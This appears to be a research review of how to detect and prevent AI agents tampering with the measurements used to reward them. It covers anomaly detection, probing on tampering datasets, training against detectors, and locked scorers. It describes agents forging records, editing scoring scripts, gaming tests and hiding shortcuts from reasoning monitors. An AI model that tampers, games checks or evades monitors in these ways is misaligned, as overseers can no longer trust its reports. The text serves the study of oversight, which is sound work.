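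Even then, a legitimate method that never appeared in the trusted set will look abnormal. If no robber ever came during training, the detector may flag the AI's first successful defence as readily as a fake video. In the discussion under *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a reader, Vaniver, objected that in the typical important case, we want something done for unusual reasons. This is a serious problem for a company that uses an AI to find solutions people wouldn't.

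Christiano tentatively suggests looking for the point where the causes of two measurements meet. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of the camera. If a new kind of defence keeps the diamond safe, the diamond still produces both readings in the usual way. But when a robber forges the two readings separately, they don't both come from the diamond. The detector would therefore accept an unfamiliar reason for the diamond's safety, as long as that safety explains why the readings agree.

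Nobody has turned this into a working method. A former ARC researcher wrote online that false alarms might occur whenever a robber brings a slightly unfamiliar drill, while colleagues expected them only in far stranger situations. The researcher also pointed out that the disagreement is hard to state properly without an algorithm to test.

### Primes, impostors and the limits of the method

According to *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the plan has three difficult parts: defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for what a model does, and checking whether an explanation applies to a particular case. ARC named finding explanations as the main technical risk.

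The third part could also fail. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks whether a model could produce the same result in two different ways that no efficient method can tell apart. The closest example comes from a test for prime numbers. To test a number n, the Fermat test picks a smaller number a and checks whether

aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n.

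Every prime passes the test. Most other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because no prime factor repeats and subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Someone searching for numbers that pass the test could therefore find 561 and believe it is prime.

In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to good sensor readings, primes to real success, and Carmichael numbers to successful tampering. A predictor might contain something like the Fermat test, which gives the right prediction in both cases without distinguishing between them.

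The Rabin–Miller test is a better test for primes. It starts from 2⁵⁶⁰, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, and keeps halving the exponent. 2²⁸⁰ also leaves 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only such roots would be 1 and 560, so 561 is not prime. But mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they had efficient tests that also identify Carmichael numbers as composite. Training could similarly produce a good predictor without producing a way to recognise tampering.

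Christiano knew of no clear example of two mechanisms that nobody can efficiently distinguish, but he gave only about a 20% chance that a general rule is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. Without such a rule, fixing the reporter's incentives may not be enough, because there may be no efficient honest reporter for training to find. Studying the network's internals would not help either. His fallback is to protect the sensors so well that tampering is harder than doing the task.

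The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has identified a possible limit of mechanistic anomaly detection, but has not proved that the method must fail or shown that it works. Its recent research addresses an earlier step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network from its weights, more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. This is still far from explaining why a large model predicts that three records will agree.

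Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, still wants to use explanations to define better training objectives. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance that good explanations are practical to find at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He adds in a footnote that ARC has recently spent little time on basing rewards on the causes of agreement, because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

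Simpler detectors don't need a full explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many that use a model's internal features. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

### Why tampering may be easier to find than other secrets

Roger and colleagues argue that detecting tampering may be easier than eliciting arbitrary hidden knowledge, because tampering with several measurements has a structure that a detector could use. They call this view speculative.

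Their first reason is that failed tampering can leave evidence, because the records the agent forged contradict the ones it failed to forge. In an honest failure, all the measurements usually show failure, so they don't contradict each other.

Suppose the repair agent tries to forge three records, and each forgery independently succeeds 90% of the time. All three succeed in about 73% of attempts (0.9³). In another 27%, only one or two succeed, so the records contradict each other. A detector could learn from these cases what attempted tampering looks like inside the model, then look for the same signs when all three records agree.

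The evidence becomes scarcer as the agent improves. If each forgery succeeds 99% of the time, only about 3% of attempts leave a contradiction. Training also rewards the agent for avoiding contradictions. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could produce examples of partial tampering themselves, since tampering with one instrument is easier than tampering with all of them.

ARC has considered a more direct test, which the former researcher also described. It removes some of the agent's planned actions and uses the predictor to estimate what the sensors would then show. If the plan involves no tampering, removing actions may lead to a stolen diamond, but the camera feeds should still be consistent. If the plan is to fake both feeds, removing half of it may leave one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal.

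Testing every combination of actions is impractical for long plans, since 20 actions give more than a million combinations. A search might need to test only some of them. If the AI hires someone else to do the tampering, the plan may have no half-finished version that leaves a contradiction. Honest defence can also look like tampering. If the AI protects both cameras from a robber, removing half of its actions leaves one camera unprotected. Roger and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own argument.

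Their second reason, which also underlies mechanistic anomaly detection, is that real and faked agreement between measurements have different causes. They illustrate it with an imaginary helper, Rob the Robot, who understands only how the predictor works on trusted examples. Rob sees how the predictor arrived at one measurement and must infer what it will predict for the others. When the diamond is really there, Rob recognises the step that calculates "the diamond is in the vault" and can infer the rest. When the measurement is fake, that step doesn't explain the prediction, so Rob can't tell what the other measurements will show.

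This works only if the predictor calculates the real outcome once and uses it for every measurement, which it may not need to do. For instance, the predictor could work out whether a program will pass its tests by checking the lines of code that each test runs, without working out whether the whole program is correct. Rob would then have no shared step to recognise.

### Which tasks have measurements good enough to protect?

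Both arguments depend on measurements that would be reliable if nobody tampered with them. Roger and colleagues think many useful tasks have such measurements. If an AI runs a power plant, for example, the worst ordinary failures are concrete and show up quickly, such as the plant buying electricity and reselling it instead of generating any. Training the AI not to tamper with the meters would then provide much of the supervision it needs.

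They go further and expect tampering detection to solve the ordinary, low-stakes version of ELK for plain facts "in nearly all cases". A reviewer objected online that people can't build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they will want advanced AI to do. The reviewer still thought the problem was worth studying, partly as a test bed for other ways to detect reward hacking.

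Roger and colleagues concede part of this. They expect supervisors to need results soon after the AI acts, usually within a week, and some work has no clear result that early. Their example is an AI doing alignment research. If people can recognise good research only once it has produced a complete solution, even perfect tampering detection won't catch an AI that deliberately does poor research along the way.

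A reply in the online discussion of the paper defines measurement more broadly. A supervisor could ask the predictor about anything a person might later observe, including the results of tests not yet planned, and have other AIs help interpret the answers. Tampering detection would then be useful wherever a bad result would show up by default but the AI could hide it. It would not help with results that appear too late or that people could never observe.

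This makes the idea more widely useful, but it doesn't support the claim of "nearly all cases". The repair company could use it to find forged vibration readings, but not to find out within a week whether a repair will last 90 days, unless something measurable by then predicts that. Neither side offers a count of how many important tasks resemble finding the forged readings.

### Tampering that never fails

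Now suppose that the vibration log, the power log and the customer's confirmation all come from one database, and the agent can change all three with a single command. If the command succeeds, all three records show that the machine works. If the database rejects it, they all show that the machine is broken, just as they would after an honest repair that failed. The records never contradict each other, so a detector that learns from contradictions has no examples to learn from. Roger and colleagues accept that some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. The same problem arises if the agent is skilled enough that its tampering never fails.

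The company could test why the predicted records agree by changing the fault report from a blown fuse to a burnt-out motor. If the agent plans to replace the fuse, the predictor should now predict bad readings. It should still predict good ones if the agent plans to overwrite the database, because that prediction depends on the command and not on the machine's condition.

A prediction can also stay the same when the agent hasn't tampered with anything. If the agent replaces the whole machine, the original fault no longer matters, and the test would flag a good repair. To distinguish the two plans, the detector has to determine whether the predicted readings depend on a working machine. That may be possible here because the agent's plan shows both the command and the replacement. If nobody could read the plan, the detector would have to find that dependence in the predictor's calculations,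 and ARC's question about indistinguishable mechanisms is still open for that case.

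## How well can tampering be detected without true labels?

To train a classifier on labelled examples of tampering, the repair company would have to inspect its machines so that it could label the tickets correctly. In 2023, Roger and colleagues built four datasets to test whether researchers can turn a model that predicts measurements into one that recognises tampering, without showing it which examples are false.

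### The task and the score

Each example has a text (such as a plan or a piece of code), several measurements that each show success or failure, and a real outcome. In the trusted set, people can rule out tampering, so the measurements always match the real outcome. The untrusted set is larger and harder, and some of its measurements are false. A developer might get these two sets by first training an agent to imitate people, which keeps its actions easy to follow, and then training it on rewards until people are no longer sure what it is doing.

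Detector builders can use the texts and the measurements, and they know which set each example comes from. Roger and colleagues held back the real outcomes of the untrusted examples and used them only to score the detectors and to train a comparison model, which shows how well a detector would do with true labels.

When every measurement shows success, the case is a real positive if success occurred and a fake positive if it did not. The detector gives each case a score, which should be higher for real positives. Its quality is measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a random real positive above a random fake positive. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

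Suppose a detector scores two real repairs at 0.9 and 0.6, and two forged ones at 0.7 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four pairs of a real and a forged repair correctly, but scores one forged repair (0.7) above a real one (0.6). Its AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Cases where a measurement shows failure don't count, because an agent gains nothing from a record that makes its work look bad.

### Four datasets

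"Diamond in a vault" turns the ELK thought experiment into short Python programs. Each program starts with a vault, a list that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run a few lines of code. Three measurements check whether the shiniest object in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as a diamond, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

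In one fake positive, the protector puts a hard rock in the vault, rewrites the shine function to always return the right number, and rewrites the description to always list a diamond. The robber then removes the diamond. The rock passes the hardness check, and the rewritten code makes the other two checks pass. In a similar-looking real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass instead of the diamond.

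Roger and colleagues generated the programs from 29 easy action templates, which never lead to tampering, and 76 hard ones. They made eight versions of the dataset, each leaving out a different random quarter of the hard templates.

In "generated stories", GPT-4 writes a story about an AI that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. The story describes the AI's plan but ends before the AI carries it out. GPT-4 then predicts three measurements: what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a phone call to the bank, and in the transaction records. GPT-4 is also asked whether the account would really contain the money, and its answer is treated as the real outcome. In one fake positive, the AI plans to copy the bank's website, send the auditor there with a forged email, and answer the auditor's calls in the voices of invented customers. To make the task harder, some honest plans also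 use hacking or forgery to earn the money.

"Text properties" is much more contrived. The input is a piece of text with a list of edits, each applied only if the text meets a condition, such as using technical language. The real outcome is whether the text meets the last condition on the list. That condition triggers three edits, which add joy, predictions about the future and a reference to a film. A language model makes the edits that apply, and GPT-4 checks the result for each of the three features. Other conditions can trigger similar edits, so all three features may appear even when the last condition doesn't hold.

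In "function correctness", the input is a program with 5 to 10 tests, and the measurements are the test results. One fake positive is a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first. It passes because the tests only cover 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. This is strictly gaming a metric rather than tampering, because the tests accurately record what the function returns. The trusted set consists of functions with at most four lines.

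| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives | Real positives (untrusted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 per version | 20% | 8% | 32% |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 11% | 13% | 16% |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 2% | 20% |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% | 36% |

The rest are untrusted examples in which at least one measurement shows failure. Three of the four evaluation sets contain a much larger share of fake positives, up to 40%, so that there are enough for a reliable score.

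### Turning a predictor into a detector

All the techniques start from a language model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, z, called an embedding. A probe is a small classifier that converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability p that the label is 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss L(p, y), which is −log p if the correct label y is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0. The loss is 0.69 when p = 0.5, and 4.6 when p = 0.99 for an example labelled 0.

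Let a be 1 if all of an example's measurements show success and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, on the trusted set alone minimises the average of

L(p, a) over trusted examples.

In the trusted set, all the measurements show success exactly when success occurred, so the detector might learn to predict either one, just as a reporter might become a direct translator or a human simulator. The method works if the real outcome happens to be easier for the model to compute than the measurements.

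Roger and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on both sets to predict *a* and every measurement. They used this predictor as a second baseline, in case it predicted success less confidently for fake positives. Most of the other techniques leave the predictor unchanged and train a new probe on its embeddings.

Probing for evidence of tampering uses the contradictions that failed tampering can leave behind. Let c be 1 if an example's measurements agree and 0 if they contradict each other. The probe minimises the average of

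L(p, c) over trusted examples and contradictory untrusted examples.

For the repair company, this means comparing trusted tickets with tickets whose records conflict, for example because the vibration log shows that the machine works but the power log shows that it doesn't. Researchers then apply the probe to tickets whose records all agree, hoping that the model's internal activity is similar whether a forgery succeeds fully or only partly.

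Dirtiness probing ignores contradictions and uses only examples where every measurement shows success. With t equal to 1 for trusted examples and 0 for untrusted ones, the probe minimises the average of

L(p, t) over all apparent successes.

Real and fake positives from the untrusted set are both labeled 0, so the labels don't distinguish them. The technique relies on fake positives looking more unusual than real ones, which makes them easier to tell from trusted successes. But a legitimate repair of an unfamiliar kind could look just as unusual.

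Probing after concept erasure, or PACE, first deletes the information about what the measurements show. It takes the average embedding of untrusted apparent successes, subtracts the average embedding of the other untrusted examples, and scales the result to length 1. Call this direction n. It then removes that direction from every embedding,

z′ = z − (z · n)n,

and trains a probe on z′ to predict a on the trusted set.

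A simplified case shows why this might help. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the records show success, and the second is 1 if the machine works. A real repair is (1, 1), an honest failure is (0, 0) and a forgery is (1, 0). The trusted set has no forgeries, so an ordinary probe can rely on the first number, and it will then give forgeries full marks. If a share f of the untrusted apparent successes are forgeries, the average apparent success is (1, 1 − f), so n points along (1, 1 − f). Up to a constant, what remains after the deletion is

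f for a real repair, 0 for an honest failure, and −(1 − f) for a forgery.

With f at 20%, the values are 0.2 for a real repair, 0 for an honest failure and −0.8 for a forgery. The probe learns from the trusted set that higher means success, so it ranks forgeries last. But with f at 1%, a real repair and an honest failure differ by only 0.01 in the trusted set, and in a noisy network the probe might not detect the difference. This fits what Roger and colleagues observed when they varied the ratio of fake to real positives in the diamond dataset. PACE beat the other techniques only when that ratio was high.

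Exclusion fine-tuning changes the whole model. It trains predictions of the individual measurements on all the data, but leaves untrusted apparent successes out of the training for the overall prediction. With p₀ as the prediction of a and pᵢ as the prediction of measurement mᵢ, the loss combines

L(p₀, a) over everything except untrusted apparent successes

and

Σ L(pᵢ, mᵢ) over everything.

On the diamond dataset, the technique scored 0.89, and it scored 0.90 when Roger and colleagues dropped the individual measurements. One explanation of why the technique works is therefore probably wrong, because it treats those measurements as essential. According to that explanation, the model needs signs of tampering to predict the individual measurements, but in the remaining data these signs should contribute little to the overall prediction, so that prediction may come to rely on the real outcome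 alone.

### Results on the diamonds and the stories

On the diamond dataset, PACE, exclusion fine-tuning, dirtiness probing and probing for evidence of tampering all beat the simple baselines. In one analysis, Roger and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93 for evidence of tampering and 0.91 for dirtiness. Other researchers, in a later paper, report Roger and colleagues' result for evidence of tampering as 0.95.

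The paper gives conflicting descriptions of how close this is to the ceiling, which is a probe trained on the true labels. The results section says that no technique comes close to it, while the summary table and the discussion say that the best ones nearly match it. Both descriptions can be defended. A detector at 0.95 is at most 0.05 below any ceiling, which sounds close. But it ranks one pair in 20 wrongly, and if the ceiling were 0.99, for example, the probe would rank only one in 100 wrongly. The more cautious description is the better guide for anyone who wants to rely on the detector, because its errors matter most in use.

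An AUROC also doesn't determine a cut-off. Suppose the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, and a company wants to let through only 5% of the fakes. At an AUROC of 0.93, it would have to reject about a third of the real successes. If 800 of 1,000 apparent successes are real, it would keep about 540 real ones and 10 fakes, which cuts the share of fakes from 20% to about 2%. This filter would greatly improve a training signal, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a particular machine is safe to use.

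The company would have to choose the cut-off without labels. Roger and colleagues did this by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the unlabelled scores and treating the lower one as the fakes. They aimed to let through 5% of fakes, and let through 3.8% with one probe and 3.5% with the other. They warn that real data may not fall neatly into two groups.

On the diamond dataset, the detectors did about as well on programs built from action templates left out of training, so they had not just memorised particular tricks. But they also did about as well when Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and other common words, with arbitrary letters. The models were therefore probably relying more on patterns in the data than on a prior understanding of code, and those patterns might not exist in real tampering.

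On the generated stories, probing for evidence of tampering again did best, with an AUROC of about 0.86. Dirtiness probing and PACE did somewhat worse, and exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly. A probe trained with true labels was nearly perfect, so the gap here is large. Some probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. Using such a detector would be worse than using none, and a company without true labels would have no direct way to notice the problem.

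Evidence probing and dirtiness probing both fully solved an easier version of the stories. The best technique failed on another version, in which Roger and colleagues added a note to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would contradict each other and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe could then learn "the auditor will find evidence" instead of "there is tampering", and so miss successful forgeries, where the auditor finds nothing. The note is artificial, but a capable model might work out the same information itself, since an agent that plans to forge three records has reason to consider whether they will match. Training a whole model to recognise evidence of tampering, instead of a probe on top of the predictor, worked much better on this version, and some variants scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

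### Why function correctness defeated every technique

Evidence probing also did best on text properties, though it stayed well below the ceiling. This is slightly odd, because contradictory measurements in that dataset often arise by chance and are not strong evidence of tampering. A possible explanation is that the probe partly learns to recognise untrusted examples, as dirtiness probing does, because every contradictory example comes from the untrusted set.

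On function correctness, no technique beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues mainly blame the predictor. When they fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters to predict the test results, its AUROC was only 0.77 for individual tests and 0.80 for whether all of them would pass. The corresponding figures for the diamond dataset were 0.97 and 0.93. Even a detector trained on the true labels did badly at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, which suggests that the model hadn't learned the difference well enough for the other techniques to extract it.

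Larger models might fix that, but they would not fix the dataset's second problem. In 45% of the untrusted examples, a program passes some of its tests and fails others, as programs with ordinary bugs do. A probe trained on contradictory results would therefore learn to recognise bugs that tests catch, which may look nothing like the bugs that tests miss. The technique needs measurements that disagree only when somebody has interfered with them. Many software tests don't meet this requirement because they check different things, but three sensors on one machine might.

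### How far the datasets are from real tampering

The four datasets are artificial to different degrees, and the least realistic one gave the best scores. The function correctness dataset is closest to a problem developers already have, but even there the model sees the tests in its input. The stories describe plans that no agent carried out, and GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the real outcomes. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that simply asking a capable language model would solve some of the datasets. They used smaller models to stand in for a future case where the model knows something nobody can check.

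The diamond evaluation also leaves out cases where the diamond is safe but the protector has tampered with a measurement anyway. These cases make up half of the generated data. Roger and colleagues kept them only for training, reasoning that detecting either a missing diamond or tampering would remove an agent's incentive to tamper. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the two groups cleaner than a company's tickets would be. Those tickets could include cases where an agent repairs a machine and also overwrites its record as a precaution, which would fit neither group.

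A more important limitation is that the data was fixed. People wrote the tampering actions, or prompts for them, and no agent learned to avoid the detector. Roger and colleagues list this as future work and expect their techniques to fail seriously in some central cases of tampering.

The follow-up *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* connects the task to research at OpenAI on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. The hope in that research is that the strong model will learn the intended task instead of copying the weak model's mistakes. The follow-up argues that tampering detection is more likely to work than the general problem, but less valuable to solve because it is only one case of it.

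### When no forgery ever fails

Two years later, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) retested the diamond and story datasets with a method that uses neither contradictions nor the untrusted measurements.

Their method trains two classifiers together. Both must give the right answers on the trusted set, where the measurements always match the real outcome. On the untrusted set, training pushes the classifiers to disagree, but only on the examples where they already disagree most. Suppose there are 100 untrusted examples and the researchers assume at least 10% involve tampering. The method picks the 10 examples where the first classifier leans most towards failure and the second towards success, and trains each to be more confident in its answer. If all goes well, the first ends up tracking the real outcome and the second tracks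 what the measurements show. The researchers don't need labels to tell the classifiers apart, because a fake positive is always a real failure that the measurements show as a success.

On the diamond dataset, this method scored within 0.01 of probing for evidence of tampering, which was still the best technique. On the stories, it was further behind but well ahead of the simple baselines. Daniels and colleagues suggest that such methods may be useful against an agent too sophisticated to leave traces of failed attempts. The repair company has this problem if one command changes all three records.

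The assumed 10% is a weak point. If only one ticket in 100 is forged, the method still forces the classifiers to disagree about ten, and nine of those disagreements will be about something other than forgery. The classifiers can also satisfy the training by disagreeing over an irrelevant feature, such as ticket length, provided this doesn't hurt their answers on the trusted set. Daniels and colleagues propose ways to choose the percentage from the data, but describe their rule as somewhat ad hoc.

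Daniels and colleagues also retested the older technique, probing for evidence of tampering. It scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in the original experiments. On the stories, the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 14% to about 4%, although the technique was nominally the same. The researchers suspect that small differences in how the predictor was initialised and in the order of its training data caused the gap, and they caution against comparing the two sets of scores directly. If they are right, luck in training the predictor can affect detection more than the choice between good techniques, and a company without true labels could not tell whether it had been lucky.

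They did not retest text properties or function correctness, so the higher scores don't show that anyone has overcome the failures there.

### Alice, Bob and anomalies inside the model

Researchers have also tried to detect unusual processing without contradictory measurements. In 2024, Mallen and colleagues introduced "quirky" language models, trained to answer questions correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. The models represent the right answer internally in both cases, and the researchers know which prompts will lead them to give a wrong one.

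*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* used them for the test mentioned earlier, in which no detector worked everywhere. The trusted set was easy questions with Alice-like behaviour, and the detectors had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like behaviour on hard questions. One of the simplest detectors measures how far a model's internal activity on a new question is from its average on the trusted set, allowing for how much that activity usually varies.

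In the original data, a detector could succeed just by noticing that the prompt didn't say "Alice". The researchers so used 16 names for each kind of behaviour and reserved some for testing. This made detection harder on nearly every task, often much harder, which suggests that earlier scores had depended partly on the names.

Results then depended heavily on the model. With unlabelled test data to learn from, the same detector averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on a Mistral model and 0.79 on a Llama model of similar size. Detectors generally did somewhat worse with trusted data alone, which is all a company has if it wants to catch tampering the first time it happens. On tasks other than arithmetic, the Llama model's average scores were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

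These experiments concern a bad rule of thumb triggered by a name, so they are only indirect evidence about tampering. But they show how easily a detector can learn the experimenters' labelling scheme instead of the behaviour it is meant to find. Probing for evidence of tampering could fail similarly if contradictory tickets differ from trusted ones in some way unrelated to forgery.

### Models that hide things for real

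A model trained by researchers to keep a secret may hide it in an unusually simple way. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied models whose developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive topics, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the information.

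The test used 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a second model had supplied and a third had checked. Asking a censored model whether its own answer was false worked almost as well as asking an uncensored one. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and required less computation. The most reliable ways to get truthful answers were to have the model continue plain text outside its usual chat format, to show it examples of honest answers, or to train it on honesty in general. The strongest methods also helped with larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the falsehoods.

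This is encouraging because nobody built the models to be easy test cases. But Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions they always refused, which makes the hidden knowledge fairly easy to elicit. The facts are also public, so a model that says its own answer is false only has to report what most sources say. An agent that has forged a vibration log would have to report something that nobody has written down and that its supervisors don't believe.

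Test models can also be too easy to break. In October 2026, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, set out three properties that a useful one should have:

- selectivity, which means that it withholds an answer only when its overseer would not find it alone;
- robustness, which means that it keeps withholding the answer when people try to extract it;
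- retention, which means that it still has the knowledge it withholds.

If a test model lacks robustness, a successful extraction is little evidence that the method is good, since almost any method would have worked. A failed extraction is also weak evidence if the model lacks retention, because there may be nothing left to extract. Finke and colleagues compared several earlier kinds of test model on a task in which a model reviews code for a weaker overseer. Many revealed the hidden information after some persistent questioning or a little further training, even on unrelated material. The team's own model resisted much better and kept the other two properties, though they don't claim that it would resist every method.

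The diamond and story datasets do not provide a test of this kind, because their predictors were not trained to hide anything. The high scores on them show that the information can be present and usable in such a model, but they are weaker evidence about a model whose training has rewarded concealment.

### What happens when training uses the detector

The point of detecting tampering is usually to stop rewarding it, and this changes what the agent learns. Suppose an honest repair attempt earns 0.7 on average and a forgery earns 1. A detector flags honest work with probability f and forgery with probability q, and each flag costs the agent c points. The expected rewards are then

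0.7 − fc for honest work and 1 − qc for forgery.

Honest work has a higher expected reward than forgery only if c(q − f) is greater than 0.3, where c is the penalty for being flagged, q is the rate at which the detector flags forgeries, and f is the rate at which it flags honest work. Suppose the detector flags 5% of honest work, 90% of clumsy forgeries and 10% of careful ones. With a penalty of 1, the expected reward is 0.65 for honest work, 0.10 for clumsy forgery and 0.90 for careful forgery, so careful forgery is still the best policy. Raising the penalty to 7 would make honest work better than careful forgery (0.35 against 0.30), but it would also cut the reward for honest work by nearly half. If the agent finds a forgery that the detector flags no more often than honest work, no penalty can make honest work the better policy.

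Throwing away flagged examples instead of penalising them creates a similar pressure, because training still reinforces the tampering that the detector misses. Roger and colleagues hope developers can keep updating the detector until tampering stops. That depends on the detector improving faster than the agent's ability to evade it, and their fixed datasets can't measure whether it would.

In *REALab*, agents trained against a tampering detector learned to evade it. A recent case from Google involves a language model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. That text is a monitor's best evidence for some kinds of misbehaviour. In METR's tests, the best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for deliberate underperformance, and access to the reasoning was essential for detecting the latter.

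*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the reasoning to count shortcuts would have seen only the fall and thought that training was working. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

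The shortcuts in that run need not have involved false records. The model also need not have planned to hide anything, because training only had to favour reasoning that didn't mention the shortcuts. The reasoning then became a less accurate record of what the model did, just as penalising people for reporting broken machines would reduce reports without fixing any machines.

A detector that reads a model's internal activity might be harder to evade, because the model doesn't produce that activity for anyone to read. But training can change internal activity too, and none of the experiments on the tampering datasets tested whether a probe still works after a model is trained against it. It is safer to keep at least one detector out of training. Developers can then use its flags to find and repair environments that reward tampering, but keeping the training runs with the fewest flags would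 still select for undetected tampering.

Some developers already use tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, while fully explaining its mechanisms has proved difficult. The team says the translation tools form the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

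## Can the records be put beyond the agent's reach?

Since detectors aren't yet reliable enough, the repair company might try to prevent tampering instead. It could remove the agent's write access to the status field, so that only the monitoring program can set it. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of protection on software tasks, where they can lock a file, let an agent work, and compare the recorded score with one they compute themselves.

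### Locking the scoring script

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of text. The only measure of success in each task is the trained model's score on test data. The script that computes this score normally sits in the same folder as the agent's own code, so the agent can raise the score without building a better model. It can falsify the record by changing how the script computes or reports the score. It can also train the model on the test data, which is a form of gaming because the script then correctly reports the score of a model that has already seen the answers.

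Atinafu and Cohen tested two protections. One was to compute the score with a clean copy of the script kept outside the folder, and the other was to block access to the test data during training. They first ran scripted attacks to try both shortcuts, 120 times per setting with each of two language models.

| Protection | Tampering with the score succeeds | Training on the test data succeeds |
|---|---|---|
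| None | 100% | 100% |
| Outside copy of the script | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each protection alone left the other shortcut fully open, just as locking the ticket database leaves the restarts open.

The researchers then let agents work normally, with a prompt that asked only for a better score. The agent tried to change the scoring script in half of these runs and never read the test data during training. Half of all runs ended with a compromised result when the script in the folder determined the score, and none did when the outside copy determined it.

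The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The two models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are small and old, and any edit to the script counts as an attempt, whatever its purpose. Two agent designs each made half of the runs, so the figure could come entirely from one design editing the script every time. The lock's success is easier to trust, because an agent can't change its score by editing a script that doesn't produce the score.

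Using an outside copy lengthened the median run by 25% to 31%. In control runs, where the agent changed no files, full protection added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra rounds of evaluation and checking that an active agent triggers. In 11 of the 240 unprotected control runs, the reported score differed from the reference score even though the agent had changed no files, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering.

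### What a separate scorer leaves open

An agent that can't edit the scoring script may still affect what the script reads or what happens to its result. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, therefore model the whole life of an evaluation: setup, the agent's work, the handover of its results, scoring, collection of the score, and the release of logs and feedback. Their software checks six conditions along the way:

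- the agent can't see hidden answers;
- it can't change anything that belongs to the scorer;
- only declared results pass from the agent to the scorer;
- the reported score comes from the trusted scorer;
- a crash or a timeout doesn't count as a pass;
- nothing secret leaks out through logs or feedback, and nothing left over from one run affects the next.

A seventh condition is that an accepted result means what the task's designers intended. File permissions can't establish this, so BenchShield gives language-model reviewers the relevant evidence and asks them whether the condition holds.

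The evidence comes largely from the infrastructure that runs the evaluation, which can record what the agent changed, what reached the scorer and where the score came from. Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 144 runs, 60 of them replays of known exploits. It gave a verdict on 126 runs, and 121 of the verdicts (96%) were correct. It wrongly flagged three honest runs. A language model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, since the best transcript-reading monitors did much better on METR's collection.

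One reason to watch the whole run is that exploits can come late. In the exploits that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first success came about three-quarters of the way through, after the agent had done some legitimate work. Inspecting only the starting files or only the final answer would have missed these exploits.

They also checked which of 419 recorded exploits each of six common protections would have prevented on its own. Running the scorer in a separate environment did best: for each of the first four conditions, it would have removed the exploit route in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. None of the six protections helped with scorers that count a failure as a pass, or with accepted results that don't mean what the designers intended. In one case, the agent found the hidden answers in a public repository and submitted a file built from them. The isolated scorer compared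 the file with the answers and correctly found that it matched.

Recorded exploits can't show what an agent would try once a protection is in place. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested this by telling strong models to cheat on 102 tasks. They did so with the original scorers, again after moving the scorers to a separate environment, and again after a weaker model had spent up to 15 rounds finding and repairing weaknesses. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

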